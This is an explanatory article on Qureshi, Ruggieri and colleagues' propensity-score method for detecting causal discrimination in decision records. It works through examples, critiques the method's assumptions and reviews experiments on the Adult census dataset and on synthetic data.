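# Salvatore Ruggieri and colleagues on finding causal discrimination with propensity scores

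## Why a gap between groups does not by itself show discrimination

Discrimination discovery means searching records of past decisions, such as those on loans and job applications, for people or groups treated worse because of a legally protected trait like sex or ethnic origin. The decision maker may be a person, software or both. Researchers in data mining, the branch of computer science that looks for patterns in large collections of records, took up the problem in the late 2000s. Most of their early measures compared how often different groups got a bad outcome, but such a difference can have many causes besides the trait itself.

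*Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis*, a 2016 preprint by Bilal Qureshi, Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Salvatore Ruggieri, proposed a way to look for discrimination caused by group membership. Its main tool is the propensity score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person with given characteristics is to belong to the group. The four revised the preprint in 2019 with a fifth author, Dino Pedreschi, and the *Journal of Intelligent Information Systems* published it in April 2020 as *Causal inference for social discrimination reasoning*. The two versions contain different experiments, so a finding from one may not appear in the other. Kamiran and Karim had earlier worked on classifiers that avoid reproducing discrimination. Ruggieri, whom the University of Pisa lists as a full professor of computer science, had written some of the earliest papers on discrimination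 discovery with Pedreschi, also of Pisa.

### The two-by-two table

A decision record is one row of data about one person. In *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri and Turini (2016) sort its columns into those that show the person's group, the one that records the decision, and "control attributes", which are legally plausible reasons for the decision, such as an applicant's ability to repay a loan. The protected group is the group under study that the law shields, such as women. Everyone else is in the unprotected group.

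Take an invented example. A transport company receives 200 applications for driving jobs, half from women and half from men, and decides as follows.

| | Refused | Hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Men | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The risk difference (RD) is the share of refusals in the protected group minus the share in the unprotected group:

RD = 68/100 − 44/100 = 0.24

The company's refusal rate was 24 percentage points higher for women than for men. A difference of zero would mean equal refusal rates, and a negative difference would mean women were refused less often.

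Now suppose that 20 of the women and 60 of the men hold a truck-driving licence, and that the company also takes on some people without one and trains them. The two-by-two table leaves open how the company treated women and men who were alike in this respect. Three companies with very different habits could all have produced it:

| | Refused, women with licence (of 20) | Refused, men with licence (of 60) | Refused, women without (of 80) | Refused, men without (of 40) | RD at equal licence status |
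|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 4 (20%) | 12 (20%) | 64 (80%) | 32 (80%) | 0 |
| Company B | 0 (0%) | 6 (10%) | 68 (85%) | 38 (95%) | −0.10 |
| Company C | 8 (40%) | 18 (30%) | 60 (75%) | 26 (65%) | +0.10 |

In company A, the gap disappears when men and women with the same licence status are compared. In company B, it reverses. Women did better than men both with and without a licence but worse overall, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Company C treated women worse than similar men, but the difference was smaller than the overall gap.

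The arithmetic behind this is short. In each company the gap between women and men is the same at both levels of the licence; call it *d*. The overall risk difference is then *d* plus a second term, which comes from the make-up of the two groups:

RD = *d* + (share of men with a licence − share of women with a licence) × (men's refusal rate without a licence − men's refusal rate with one)

This is 0 + 0.4 × 0.60 for company A, −0.10 + 0.4 × 0.85 for company B, and 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.35 for company C. All three equal 0.24.

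Whether an analyst may set the second term aside is partly a legal question. *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) distinguishes direct discrimination, where a rule or practice treats someone less favourably on forbidden grounds than another person in a comparable situation, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at an unfair disadvantage. An employer can answer a charge of indirect discrimination with an objective justification. The survey uses the same licence as an example. Fewer women than men hold one, but a company that needs truck drivers has a legitimate reason to ask for it. The survey contrasts this with the US case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the employer demanded a high-school diploma for unskilled work that required no literacy, and so shut out most Black applicants.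 An analyst who compared only applicants with the same diploma would have missed the disadvantage at issue in *Griggs*.

### Confounders and mediators

A qualification, or any other third variable, can stand in two quite different relations to the group and the decision. A confounder is a variable that influences both group membership (or its recorded pattern) and the decision, and so distorts the comparison. Marital status is a protected trait in many laws, so take widowed applicants for a long mortgage. Age makes widowhood more likely, and a bank may also refuse older applicants more often whatever their marital status:

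widowed ← age → refusal

Widowed applicants would then show a higher refusal rate even at a bank that ignored widowhood. No later event in a person's life causes a trait like sex, so the distortion has to come from the records. If a recruiter advertised mostly to women in one town and mostly to men in another, and hired less in the first, town would be a confounder.

A mediator is a variable that group membership influences and that in turn influences the decision. If girls get less encouragement or money to learn to drive trucks, the licence is a mediator:

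sex → licence → refusal

Another arrow may run directly from sex to refusal, representing how the company treats women and men who hold the same licence. Age in the mortgage example and the licence in the hiring example have different causal roles, which will matter later. But both would appear in the data as a column correlated with group and decision, and the same subtraction would remove the influence of either.

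### Rules mined from the records

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, began with classification rules, which have the form "if an applicant has these characteristics, then the decision is this". A rule's confidence is the share of records meeting its conditions in which that decision was made. They showed that a decision maker can still discriminate after deleting the sensitive columns, because other knowledge can link the remaining columns to the protected group.

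Two years later Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, set out the search problem in full. Given a set of decision records, a list of groups and a criterion of unlawful discrimination, find every subset of the records (a "context") and every group within it for which the criterion holds. A search is necessary because a dataset may show no gap between women and men overall while older women find it extremely hard to get car loans. Their criterion is a ratio that they call the extended lift. For a group A, a context B and a decision C,

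extended lift = confidence(A and B → C) / confidence(B → C)

In an example from Ruggieri and colleagues, a lender puts 25% of all applicants from New York City in the bad credit class, but 75% of Black applicants from the city. The ratio of the second rate to the first, called the extended lift, is 3. An analyst sets a threshold α and counts every rule whose extended lift reaches it as discriminatory.

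The same machinery can find discrimination in data without a race column. Suppose that 95% of applicants from one neighbourhood fall in the bad class, and that 80% of the people there are Black according to the census. Of every 100 applicants, at most five escaped the bad class. Even if all five were Black, the other 75 of the 80 Black applicants did not escape it, which makes at least 94%, or more than 3.7 times the city's 25%. This is redlining, the refusal of credit by place of residence, recovered from records that never mention race. (The calculation takes for granted that the applicants resemble the residents whom the census counted.)

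Rules do hold something constant. One rule that Ruggieri and colleagues found in the German credit dataset, a public set of 1,000 bank customers, concerns people who wanted to buy a used car. The older women among them who were not single fell in the bad class about six times as often as used-car buyers in general. The comparison holds the purpose of the loan constant, but income, savings and employment can still differ, and each condition an analyst adds to even them out leaves fewer people. The used-car rule is based on three women. Another rule, with an extended lift of 9, concerns 18 people with large savings and one to four years in their jobs. Two of them were in the bad class, and both were over 52. Ruggieri and colleagues required at least three matching records per rule and extracted some 20 million rules that mention one of their chosen groups. Some of these will reach a high lift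 by chance, so the rules are better treated as places to start looking than as findings about the bank.

### Situation testing as a search for neighbours

Anti-discrimination lawyers had long had a more pointed way to compare like with like. In situation testing, an investigator recruits pairs of people who match on everything that should affect the outcome and differ in the protected trait, sends both to the same employer or landlord, and compares the treatment they get. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, imitated this with records that already exist. The "k-NN" of the title stands for *k* nearest neighbours, the *k* records most similar to a given one. The procedure, as Ruggieri and Turini later summarised it, runs like this:

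1. The analyst chooses the protected group, the decision and the control attributes, together with a measure of distance between two people's characteristics.
2. For each member of the protected group, say a particular woman, the program finds the *k* women and the *k* men whose characteristics lie closest to hers.
3. It subtracts the share of refusals among those men from the share among those women. With *k* = 4, three refused women and one refused man give 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. This is a risk difference again, computed for one person's surroundings instead of the whole dataset.
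4. If the number reaches a threshold *t*, the program labels her as discriminated against.
5. From all the labelled records it learns a small decision tree or a set of rules, which describes in general terms who has suffered discrimination.

Luong and colleagues also used the labels for prevention, by changing the decisions in the labelled records before training a classifier on them.

Ruggieri and Turini want laws or regulators to back the choice of *t* in step 4. They mention the American four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the best-treated group's is initial evidence of adverse impact. But no single *t* corresponds to that rule, because the rule uses a ratio and *t* is a difference. If a company hires half of the men who apply, the four-fifths line for women is ten percentage points below the men's rate. If it hires one man in ten, the line is only two points below.

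Still, the 2011 method improved on the rules because it compares each woman individually, on all the control attributes at once, and in a form that courts know. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) present their framework as an extension of that method.

The method's weak point is matching. An investigator with live testers can give them identical CVs, but an analyst with old records must use the most similar people available, who may not be very similar. Suppose a company considers only experience. It refuses 80% of applicants with none, and the rate falls by ten percentage points with each year of experience. A woman with three years applies. Her four nearest women have two, three, three and four years, which gives an average expected refusal rate of 50%. Few men with so little experience applied, so her four nearest men have four, four, five and five years,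 which gives an average of 35%. The expected risk difference is 0.15, even though the company ignores sex.

Averaging over many women will not remove the error either. If the men in the data generally have more experience, the nearest men will tend to be more experienced than the women they are matched with, which biases the gaps in the same direction. A smaller *k* gives closer matches, but with *k* = 4 a single decision changes the result by 0.25. A larger *k* makes the result more stable but includes less similar neighbours. Adding more control attributes usually makes the matches worse, since fewer people are close to each other on twenty characteristics than on two.

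In the abstract of their 2020 article, Qureshi and colleagues object that discrimination discovery relies largely on correlation and disregards confounding. This criticism is fair for the rules but somewhat harsh for the neighbour search, which removes much of the distortion when close matches exist. However, the neighbour search does not correct for the imbalance that remains between the women and the men in a neighbourhood. Qureshi and colleagues kept the neighbours and used propensity scores to weight each man among them.

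## How the method reweights the comparison group

Reweighting means letting some people count for more than others. In the driving-jobs example, 20 of the 100 women and 60 of the 100 men held a truck licence. If each man with a licence counts as a third of a person, and each man without one counts as two, the men add up to 20 with a licence and 80 without, exactly like the women. Their reweighted refusal rate is then a fairer figure to set beside the women's. Qureshi and colleagues derive weights of this kind from the propensity score and apply them to the men who resemble one particular woman. (The method works for any protected group. Women and men stand in for the two groups here.)

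### Choosing the characteristics

The analyst first chooses the characteristics, or covariates, that go into the score. These should be confounders, and Qureshi and colleagues look for them by correlation. Any column that correlates strongly with both group and decision is a candidate. A domain expert decides how strong the correlation has to be and makes the final selection.

Next the analyst removes columns that nearly duplicate the group variable, for instance those whose correlation with it exceeds 0.95. A census column that labels people "husband" or "wife" also indicates their sex. A score that used this column would separate women from men almost perfectly, so hardly any man would look comparable to a woman.

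In the 2016 preprint, Qureshi and colleagues also advise against using too many covariates, or squares and products of them, because the estimated scores can then reach 0 or 1. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, instead recommend a rich model for causal work, since a simple one can miss combinations of characteristics that affect both group and outcome. They accept that a richer model pushes scores towards 0 and 1 and makes the estimates less precise, and they leave the analyst to judge when the loss of precision is too great.

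### The propensity score

The propensity score is the probability that a person with characteristics x belongs to the protected group:

e(x) = Pr(protected | x)

Men have scores too. A man's score of 0.8 means that about 80% of the people with his recorded characteristics are women. To estimate the scores, Qureshi and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the whole dataset. This model multiplies each characteristic by a coefficient, adds up the results to get a sum s, and converts the sum into a probability:

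e(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and larger sums give scores closer to 1. The fitting does not use the decision.

The propensity score comes from Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*. They defined it, for treatments not assigned at random, as the probability that someone with given characteristics receives the treatment. The score condenses many characteristics into one number. This is useful because twenty yes-or-no characteristics can combine in more than a million ways, so most people in a dataset will have no exact match. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that among people with the same score, the characteristics have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. Two people with a score of 0.5 may still have very different characteristics, but among people with that score, these differences are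 unrelated to group membership. They also proved that if adjusting for the characteristics is enough to remove the bias from a comparison, adjusting for the score alone is enough too.

Rosenbaum and Rubin used the score to match people, to sort them into classes and to adjust regressions. Weighting by the score came later.

### From the score to a weight

The aim is to find a weight w(x) that makes the characteristics of the unprotected group look like those of the protected group:

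Pr(x | protected) = w(x) · Pr(x | unprotected)

Bayes' rule gives both distributions in terms of the score:

Pr(x | protected) = e(x) · Pr(x) / Pr(protected)

Pr(x | unprotected) = (1 − e(x)) · Pr(x) / Pr(unprotected)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes Pr(x) and leaves the weight:

w(x) = K · e(x) / (1 − e(x)), where K = Pr(unprotected) / Pr(protected)

K is the same for everyone, and the method uses the weights only to compute a weighted refusal rate, which is the total weight of the refused men divided by the total weight of all the men. K multiplies both the top and the bottom of that fraction, so it cancels. The analyst can therefore weight each man by e(x)/(1 − e(x)), the odds that someone with his characteristics is a woman.

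In the driving-jobs example, 20 of the 80 applicants with a licence are women, so the score is 0.25 and the weight is 1/3. Of the 120 applicants without a licence, 80 are women, so the score is 2/3 and the weight is 2. The following results apply these weights to the three companies from the earlier table. RDc, the causal risk difference, is the women's refusal rate (68% in all three companies) minus the men's weighted rate.

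| | Weighted refusals, men with licence | Weighted refusals, men without | Men's weighted refusal rate | RDc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 12 × 1/3 = 4 | 32 × 2 = 64 | 68% | 0 |
| Company B | 6 × 1/3 = 2 | 38 × 2 = 76 | 78% | −0.10 |
| Company C | 18 × 1/3 = 6 | 26 × 2 = 52 | 58% | +0.10 |

Splitting the applicants by licence gave the same differences. Splitting is as easy as weighting when there is a single characteristic, but weighting becomes useful when there are too many to split by.

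### One woman and her fifteen neighbours

Qureshi and colleagues return to neighbourhoods to examine how a company treated one applicant, which a company-wide figure cannot show. The 2011 method took *k* women and *k* men separately, but this one takes the *k* closest people regardless of sex, so the proportion of women varies from one woman's neighbourhood to the next. In the experiments *k* is 15. An analyst can also set a maximum distance, which may leave fewer than 15 people. If a neighbourhood contains no women or no men, the program fills the gap with a rate from the whole dataset, which makes the result less specific to that woman's neighbourhood.

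For each neighbourhood the program calculates

RDc = p₁ − p₂ᶜ

where p₁ is the share of refusals among the neighbouring women and p₂ᶜ is the weighted share among the neighbouring men. The weights come from a model of the whole dataset, but they are still the right ones here. Because the program chooses neighbours by their characteristics alone, the ratio of men to women in the neighbourhood only changes the constant K, which cancels as before.

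Qureshi and colleagues illustrate this with an invented woman whose application failed. Her 15 nearest neighbours are seven women, four of them refused, and eight men, three of them refused. The ordinary risk difference is

RD = 4/7 − 3/8 = 0.196

If all eight men have a score of 0.5, each has a weight of 0.5/0.5 = 1, and RDc is also 0.196. Now raise the score of the five accepted men to 0.8. Each of them gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the men's total weight becomes 3 + 5 × 4 = 23:

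RDc = 4/7 − 3/23 = 0.441

The decision maker accepted the men whose characteristics were more typical of women. Those characteristics evidently did not prevent the men from being accepted, so they are a poor explanation for the women's refusals, and the estimated discrimination rises.

In a third version the five accepted men have a score of 0. Nobody with their characteristics is a woman, so their weight is 0 and they drop out of the comparison:

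RDc = 4/7 − 3/3 = −0.429

The sign has changed, and the women now appear to have done better than comparable men. But the whole comparison group is down to three men. (A logistic regression with finite coefficients never gives a score of exactly 0, so this is a limiting case.)

The example also requires rather dissimilar neighbours. If all the men near a woman were alike, they would have similar scores and weights, and RDc would be close to RD. The weights matter when even the nearest people are not very near, which is where the plain neighbour search went wrong.

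How much can 15 people establish about one woman? The following standard error for the 0.441 is a rough calculation that does not come from either version of the paper. Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Li and colleagues gauge the loss with an approximation by the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which amounts to replacing the number of men with an effective number:

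effective number of men = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 23² / (3 × 1² + 5 × 4²) = 529/83 ≈ 6.4

standard error ≈ √(0.571 × 0.429 / 7 + 0.130 × 0.870 / 6.4) ≈ 0.23

The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly −0.01 to 0.89, so the data are consistent with no discrimination and with nearly the largest amount possible. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the propensity scores as known. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either way would take about 300 neighbours with the same mix of weights and decisions. In most datasets, the 300th nearest neighbour would not resemble the woman much.

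This matters because Qureshi and colleagues judge individual cases. They count a refused woman as discriminated against if the difference in her neighbourhood exceeds a threshold α. They count an accepted man as favoured if the difference in his neighbourhood exceeds α, since a positive value means that the women around him fared worse. (The 2016 preprint has a minus sign in the condition for men, which would make a man favoured where women did better.) The law or a court would set α, as with the threshold *t* of the 2011 method, and Qureshi and colleagues regard a value above it as *prima facie* evidence, a reason to investigate further. Even so, many such cases would be false alarms. If a company decided every application by tossing a coin, a neighbourhood of seven women and eight men would show a plain risk difference above 0.2 about one time in five.

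### Describing who is affected

In the last step, the program summarises thousands of individual RDc values by fitting a regression tree to those of the women who received a negative decision. A regression tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about people's characteristics. The program picks each question so that people who give the same answer have RDc values as similar as possible, and it labels the end of each branch with the average value there. A branch that ends in a high average describes a context of discrimination, such as loan applicants from a certain region or in a certain type of job. A tree fitted to accepted men can describe favouritism in the same way.

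The averages are more trustworthy than the individual values, since much of the noise in neighbourhoods of 15 cancels out over hundreds of women. Some noise remains because women who are close to each other share many of the same neighbours, so an odd decision about one man affects all of their values. The program also uses the values to select its questions, so the highest branch average is probably inflated by chance.

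### When the number is a causal effect

RDc is a difference between two refusal rates, one of them weighted, and nothing so far makes it causal. Statisticians define the causal effect it would have to equal in terms of potential outcomes, the outcomes that the same person would have under each of two conditions. For a woman who applies for a job, let Y(1) be the decision if the employer treats her as a woman and Y(0) the decision if it treats her as a man, with 1 for refusal and 0 for acceptance. Her record contains only Y(1), which is why Rosenbaum and Rubin describe causal estimation as a missing data problem.

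In the 2020 article, Qureshi and colleagues interpret RDc as an estimate of the average effect on the treated, with the protected group in the role of the people who received a treatment:

average effect on the treated = average of Y(1) among women − average of Y(0) among women

The women's actual refusal rate gives the first average. The second has to be estimated from the men's weighted refusal rate. The weights change the mix of men but not the decisions employers made about them, so the weighted rate estimates how women would have fared if employers had treated them as men. In the 2016 preprint, Qureshi and colleagues get this the wrong way round, describing the weighted rate as what would have happened to the unprotected people if they had been in the protected group.

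Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) contains an estimator of the same form as RDc and sets out the conditions under which it works. One is ignorability, or no unmeasured confounding, which means that among people with the same measured characteristics, group membership must carry no further information about Y(0). At Company A, the weights brought RDc to 0. If the company's records had left out the licence, every applicant would have had a score of 0.5, all the weights would have been equal, and omitted variable bias would have made RDc 0.24. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they explain how to read the measure. A value far from zero indicates either an effect of group membership or covariates that the analysis left out, while a value near zero means that little difference remains after the reweighting. A near-zero value does not prove fair treatment,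 because an omitted variable can also hide discrimination.

No test on the data can establish ignorability, so it has to rest on knowledge of how the decisions were made. This makes it hard to accept the claim by Qureshi and colleagues, in their 2020 article, that their approach needs no human intervention. The program can do most of the procedure by itself, but an expert sets the correlation threshold for including a covariate, which calls for a judgment about causes and can decide the result. In company A, the licence has a correlation of 0.41 with sex and 0.59 with refusal, ignoring signs. An expert who requires at least 0.4 on both keeps the licence in the model and finds no discrimination, while one who requires 0.5 drops it and finds a gap of 24 percentage points.

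RDc also needs overlap, meaning that people with any given set of characteristics could belong to either group. Rosenbaum and Rubin require every score to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Ding shows that estimating the effect on the treated requires only that no score equals 1. Every kind of woman needs some comparable men, but men unlike any woman can be left out. Scores close to 1 cause trouble even when this condition holds. A man with a score of 0.99 has a weight of 99, so in a comparison group with seven other men who have scores of 0.5, he carries 93% of the total weight. Analysts often cap such scores or discard the records, using cut-offs like 0.9 or 0.95, but these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Li and colleagues propose weighting each man by e(x) and each woman by 1 − e(x), so that no weight can exceed 1. The estimate then applies to people who could plausibly belong to either group,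 rather than to women as a whole.

The model of the score must also be correct. Ding tested this on 500 simulated datasets of 500 people each, using weighted estimates of the average effect on everyone. When the logistic regression had the right form, the estimates were off by 0.03 or less on average. When the true scores depended on the characteristics in a way the regression could not represent, the estimates were off by about 0.75. An estimator that also included a correct model of the outcome was off by 0.01 in the same datasets. RDc has no outcome model. Its neighbourhoods offer some protection, because a wrong weight does less harm among people who are already alike. An analyst can catch some of these errors before looking at any decisions by checking whether the weighted men match the women on each characteristic.

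Rosenbaum and Rubin also assume that one person's outcome does not depend on which treatment another person receives. They note that this can fail when people compete for resources, so the assumption fits hiring poorly. If an employer with one vacancy had treated a rejected woman as a man and hired her, it would have had to turn away the person who got the job, who may be one of the neighbours in her comparison group.

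## What the tests on data found

A causal measure of discrimination is hard to test on real records because nobody knows how much discrimination they contain. Such a test can show where RDc differs from the plain risk difference, but not which is closer to the truth. Researchers can learn more by altering the records in a known way, or by generating artificial records and setting the true amount of discrimination. Qureshi and colleagues mainly used real records and added one test on altered ones. Other researchers tested related estimators on artificial data.

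### Incomes treated as decisions

The 2016 preprint uses two public datasets. Adult contains 48,842 records of individuals from a US census survey. Qureshi and colleagues treat an income above $50,000 as the positive decision and a lower income as a refusal, with women as the protected group. Communities and Crime contains records of 1,994 communities. Communities with a Black majority are the protected group, and a high rate of violent crime counts as a refusal.

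Qureshi and colleagues chose covariates for the propensity score by keeping the columns that ranked in the top half both for association with the group and for association with the decision. On Adult, this rule selected marital status, age, occupation, weekly working hours and role in the household. They then discarded household role because it nearly reveals a person's sex. On the Crime data, the rule kept 48 of the 124 columns.

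They sorted the records by propensity score and averaged RD and RDc within each range of scores. For women facing discrimination on Adult, RD was higher than RDc, so RD overstated the discrimination if RDc is right. On the Crime data, RD was lower than RDc. The 2020 journal article omits the Crime data, the only dataset with that result, and uses a dataset called Census Income instead. It divides the scores into ten bins and again finds that RD mostly overstated discrimination.

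Census Income also adds little independent evidence, because it is either a copy of the Adult data or closely related to it. Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the history of the Adult data in *Retiring Adult*. They note that the public repository holds an identical copy called Census Income and a larger, closely related dataset called Census-Income (KDD).

The regression trees gave more specific results. The averages below are for women in the Adult dataset and come from the preprint. A positive number means discrimination, and a negative number means favouritism.

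| Women described by the rule | Average RDc |
|---|---|
| Married | −1.2% |
| Married, in clerical, managerial, professional or technical work | −8.2% |
| The same, working under 34.5 hours a week | −21.1% |
| Not married, or married with an absent spouse | 20.2% |
| The same, in clerical work | 27.4% |

In the 2020 article, the tree's first split separates a group averaging 13.5% from one averaging 25.8%, and the worst-affected group reaches 35.6%.

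Qureshi and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the contrast by marital status could serve as evidence of discrimination in court, since marital status should not affect income. But the tree compares each woman with similar men, not married women with unmarried women, who probably also differ in age and work history. Qureshi and colleagues also say that the method finds favouritism only among women who closely resemble men, noting that men make up 59% of the people who fit the third rule in the table. However, men are about two-thirds of the whole dataset, so women are overrepresented in that group.

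### What a census income can show

Each row of the Adult data describes a person who took part in a government survey, and that person's income depends on one or more employers, the person's own choices and much else. An income gap between similar women and men may well reflect discrimination by some of those employers, but there was no single decision maker who could have treated the women differently. The Crime data are even further from recording a decision, because a violent crime rate is not a benefit that someone grants or denies to a community.

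The $50,000 line causes a separate problem. According to Ding and colleagues, it was at the 76th percentile of individual incomes in 1994, but at the 89th percentile for women. About nine in ten women therefore count as refused, so the label gives little information about how any one woman fared. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and tried lines from $6,000 to about $70,000, training a model at each one to predict who was above it. The gap between groups in the share of people predicted to be above the line varied substantially. Findings about discrimination in Adult therefore probably depend partly on where its creators happened to set the line.

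Salimi and colleagues (2018), in *Bias in OLAP Queries*, had already advised against using Adult to study gender discrimination. They analysed it with HypDB, their tool for detecting bias in database queries. In the raw data, 11% of women and 30% of men had high incomes, but the gap shrank greatly after adjustment, and marital status accounted for most of the difference. They say this is because the income column comes from tax forms, on which a married couple can report a joint income. If both spouses are recorded with the couple's joint income, married women will look about as well off as married men, which roughly matches the −1.2% in the preprint's tree.

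This explanation may be wrong. Ding and colleagues describe the column as individual income, and they matched 13 of Adult's 15 columns exactly to the original survey files. The two exceptions were native country and the survey weight, so income was among the exact matches. If they are right, the reason why marriage matters so much remains open. But Salimi and colleagues also found that education was the second-largest contributor to the gap, and education is missing from the preprint's propensity score. (It may still have influenced which people counted as neighbours.)

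Adult remains popular despite these faults. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists it as the most used dataset in its field, with 48 studies. Ding and colleagues built a replacement, ACSIncome, from a much larger and more recent census survey. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods, includes both datasets. ACSIncome lets researchers change the income threshold, but it still contains no decision that an analyst could examine for discrimination.

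Salimi and colleagues also analysed records of real decisions, from the 1973 graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the university admitted a lower share of women than of men. After they adjusted for department, the difference reversed, because women had applied more often to departments with low acceptance rates. These records lack the applicants' qualifications, so they cannot settle the causal question either.

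### Signs of trouble in the numbers

Some of the preprint's results are hard to believe even as descriptions of the Adult dataset. Among unmarried women in clerical work who worked under 34.5 hours a week, Qureshi and colleagues report an average RDc of 29.3%. The women's refusal rate cannot exceed 100%, so the men's weighted rate must have averaged 70.7% or less. This means that at least 29.3% of the supposedly comparable men, after weighting, had incomes above $50,000, almost the same as the 30% for all men in the dataset. Most men in the dataset surely had better-paid situations than an unmarried part-time clerk, so the men in these comparisons were probably not very similar to the women.

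One possible cause is how the program handles neighbourhoods with no men, where it needs a substitute for the men's refusal rate. The preprint specifies the share of positive decisions in the whole dataset, about 24% on Adult, although the obvious choice is the overall refusal rate, about 76%. For a woman whose 15 neighbours are all women, 14 of them with low incomes, using the refusal rate gives a difference of 0.93 − 0.76 = 0.17, while using the share of positive decisions gives 0.93 − 0.24 = 0.69. The formula may be a misprint, but if the program followed it, it greatly exaggerated discrimination where men were scarce. Where nine in ten people are women, about one neighbourhood in five would have no men.

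Another possible cause is the household column. Qureshi and colleagues removed it from the propensity score, but their definition of the distance between people uses every column except group and decision. If the household column stayed in the distance, wives would have tended to be closest to other wives, and husbands to other husbands.

On the Adult dataset, average discrimination was high at low propensity scores, lowest around 0.5 and highest at high scores. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that women face more discrimination when their characteristics are more typical of women. But the averages include only people with a positive difference, whom the method had already classed as discriminated against, so they would be positive even if the differences were pure noise.

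A company that decides by tossing a coin shows how large this effect can be. In neighbourhoods of seven women and eight men, the plain risk difference averages zero overall, but it averages 0.21 among the neighbourhoods where it is positive. With 14 women and one man, that second average rises to 0.50, because the difference can be positive only if the company accepted the man. It is also 0.50 with one woman and 14 men. Noise alone therefore produces a curve that is lowest where the sexes are evenly mixed and higher at both ends, much like the curve for Adult.

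The trees in the 2020 article leave out people with a value of zero, which moves a branch's average further from zero. The article's figure of 35.6% is probably also inflated by chance, because it is the highest average of any branch.

Neither version reports confidence intervals, which would help readers judge how much of this is noise. Alvarez and Ruggieri do report them for all the experiments in their 2025 paper. They call an individual case statistically significant only if the whole interval lies above the difference the analyst is prepared to accept, usually zero.

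### Altering the records

In the preprint's other test, Qureshi and colleagues made three altered copies of Adult. In the first, they changed the incomes of a random 80% of high-income divorced people to low. They did the same for clerical workers in the second copy and for people whose highest degree was a bachelor's in the third. The propensity score includes marital status and occupation but not education.

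Each alteration applied to women and men alike, but it could still widen the overall gap between the sexes, for instance because women are more likely than men to do clerical work. A measure that does not separate the effect of occupation from that of sex would then attribute the clerks' lost incomes to sex. The test can therefore show whether the method wrongly reports sex discrimination, but not whether it detects real sex discrimination, since Qureshi and colleagues did not add any.

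The plain risk difference barely changed in the copies with altered divorcees and clerks, while RDc fell, especially at high propensity scores. In the copy with altered graduates, the gap between the two measures stayed about the same. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the confounders explain a considerable part of the plain difference.

A sound method should produce the fall in RDc, but a cruder one could too. If 20% of male clerks and 10% of female clerks had high incomes at first, removing 80% of these incomes would leave 4% and 2%. The gap among clerks would shrink from ten points to two without any adjustment for confounding. The plain measure hardly moved, so it did not raise a false alarm either. The results are compatible with the method working as intended, but they give little reason to prefer it to the plain neighbour search.

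Qureshi and colleagues also used the trees as a check. They report that in the copies with altered divorcees and clerks, no tree split by sex after splitting on whether a person was divorced or a clerk, and they count this as correctly identifying the change. However, they describe the method as fitting each tree to one group at a time, and a tree fitted only to women could never split by sex. The result is informative only if they fitted these trees to both sexes, which they do not mention in the preprint.

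The preprint contains no experiment that alters only women's records to test whether the method detects the added effect. An analyst could change, say, 30% of female clerks' high incomes to low ones, calculate how much the true difference had grown, and check whether RDc grew by the same amount. Repeating this with many random draws would also show how often the method misses an effect of a given size.

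### Artificial data with a known answer

In *Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators*, Ogura and Takeda (2020) tested propensity weighting on data in which they had set the true amount of discrimination. They aimed for fair prediction, meaning models whose outputs do not reproduce discrimination in the training data. They describe the work of Qureshi and colleagues as similar, but note that it aims to discover discrimination and computes its estimates among nearest neighbours.

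They wanted to improve on a method that Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) presented in *Controlling Attribute Effect in Linear Regression*. Kamiran was also a co-author, so two of the people behind RDc had already used propensity scores against discrimination. Calders and colleagues wanted to remove the influence of an attribute such as sex from a linear model, except for the part that legitimate characteristics could justify. As Ogura and Takeda describe the method, it sorts people by propensity score into five strata and requires the average prediction to be the same for both groups within each stratum. People in the same stratum have similar scores, so legitimate characteristics should account for little of any difference between the groups within it.

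Ogura and Takeda generated 2,000 artificial people at a time, normally with 14 characteristics, four of which could legitimately explain a difference in outcome. These characteristics had different averages in the two groups. The outcome was a number, such as a salary, which they calculated as a weighted sum of the characteristics, plus a fixed amount for group membership, plus random noise. They ran the experiments on the artificial data 50 times and concentrated on three situations that they expected to be difficult for stratification:

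- **Unequal groups:** 80% of people belong to one group.
- **Few characteristics:** each person has only seven, and two of them are legitimate explanations.
- **Revealing characteristics:** the groups differ so much that the propensity score almost gives away who belongs to which.

Ruggieri and colleagues compared four estimates with the true amount of discrimination. The table gives the squared errors, so smaller numbers are better. The doubly robust estimate combines propensity weights with a model of the outcome.

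| | Plain difference | Stratification | Propensity weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal groups | 48.6 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Few characteristics | 9.4 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Revealing characteristics | 110.5 | 14.9 | 21.4 | 1.6 |

All three propensity methods were far more accurate than the plain difference. This is the best evidence from these experiments for the general idea behind RDc, because the right answer is known here. Weighting did better than stratification in two of the three situations.

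That second comparison is not quite fair to stratification, because Ogura and Takeda squared the error in each stratum and then averaged the squares. If one stratum overestimates the discrimination by 3 and another underestimates it by 3, their average is exactly right, but this calculation gives an error of 9. An analyst who wanted a single figure would average the estimates first. Stratification still had the lower error when the characteristics were revealing.

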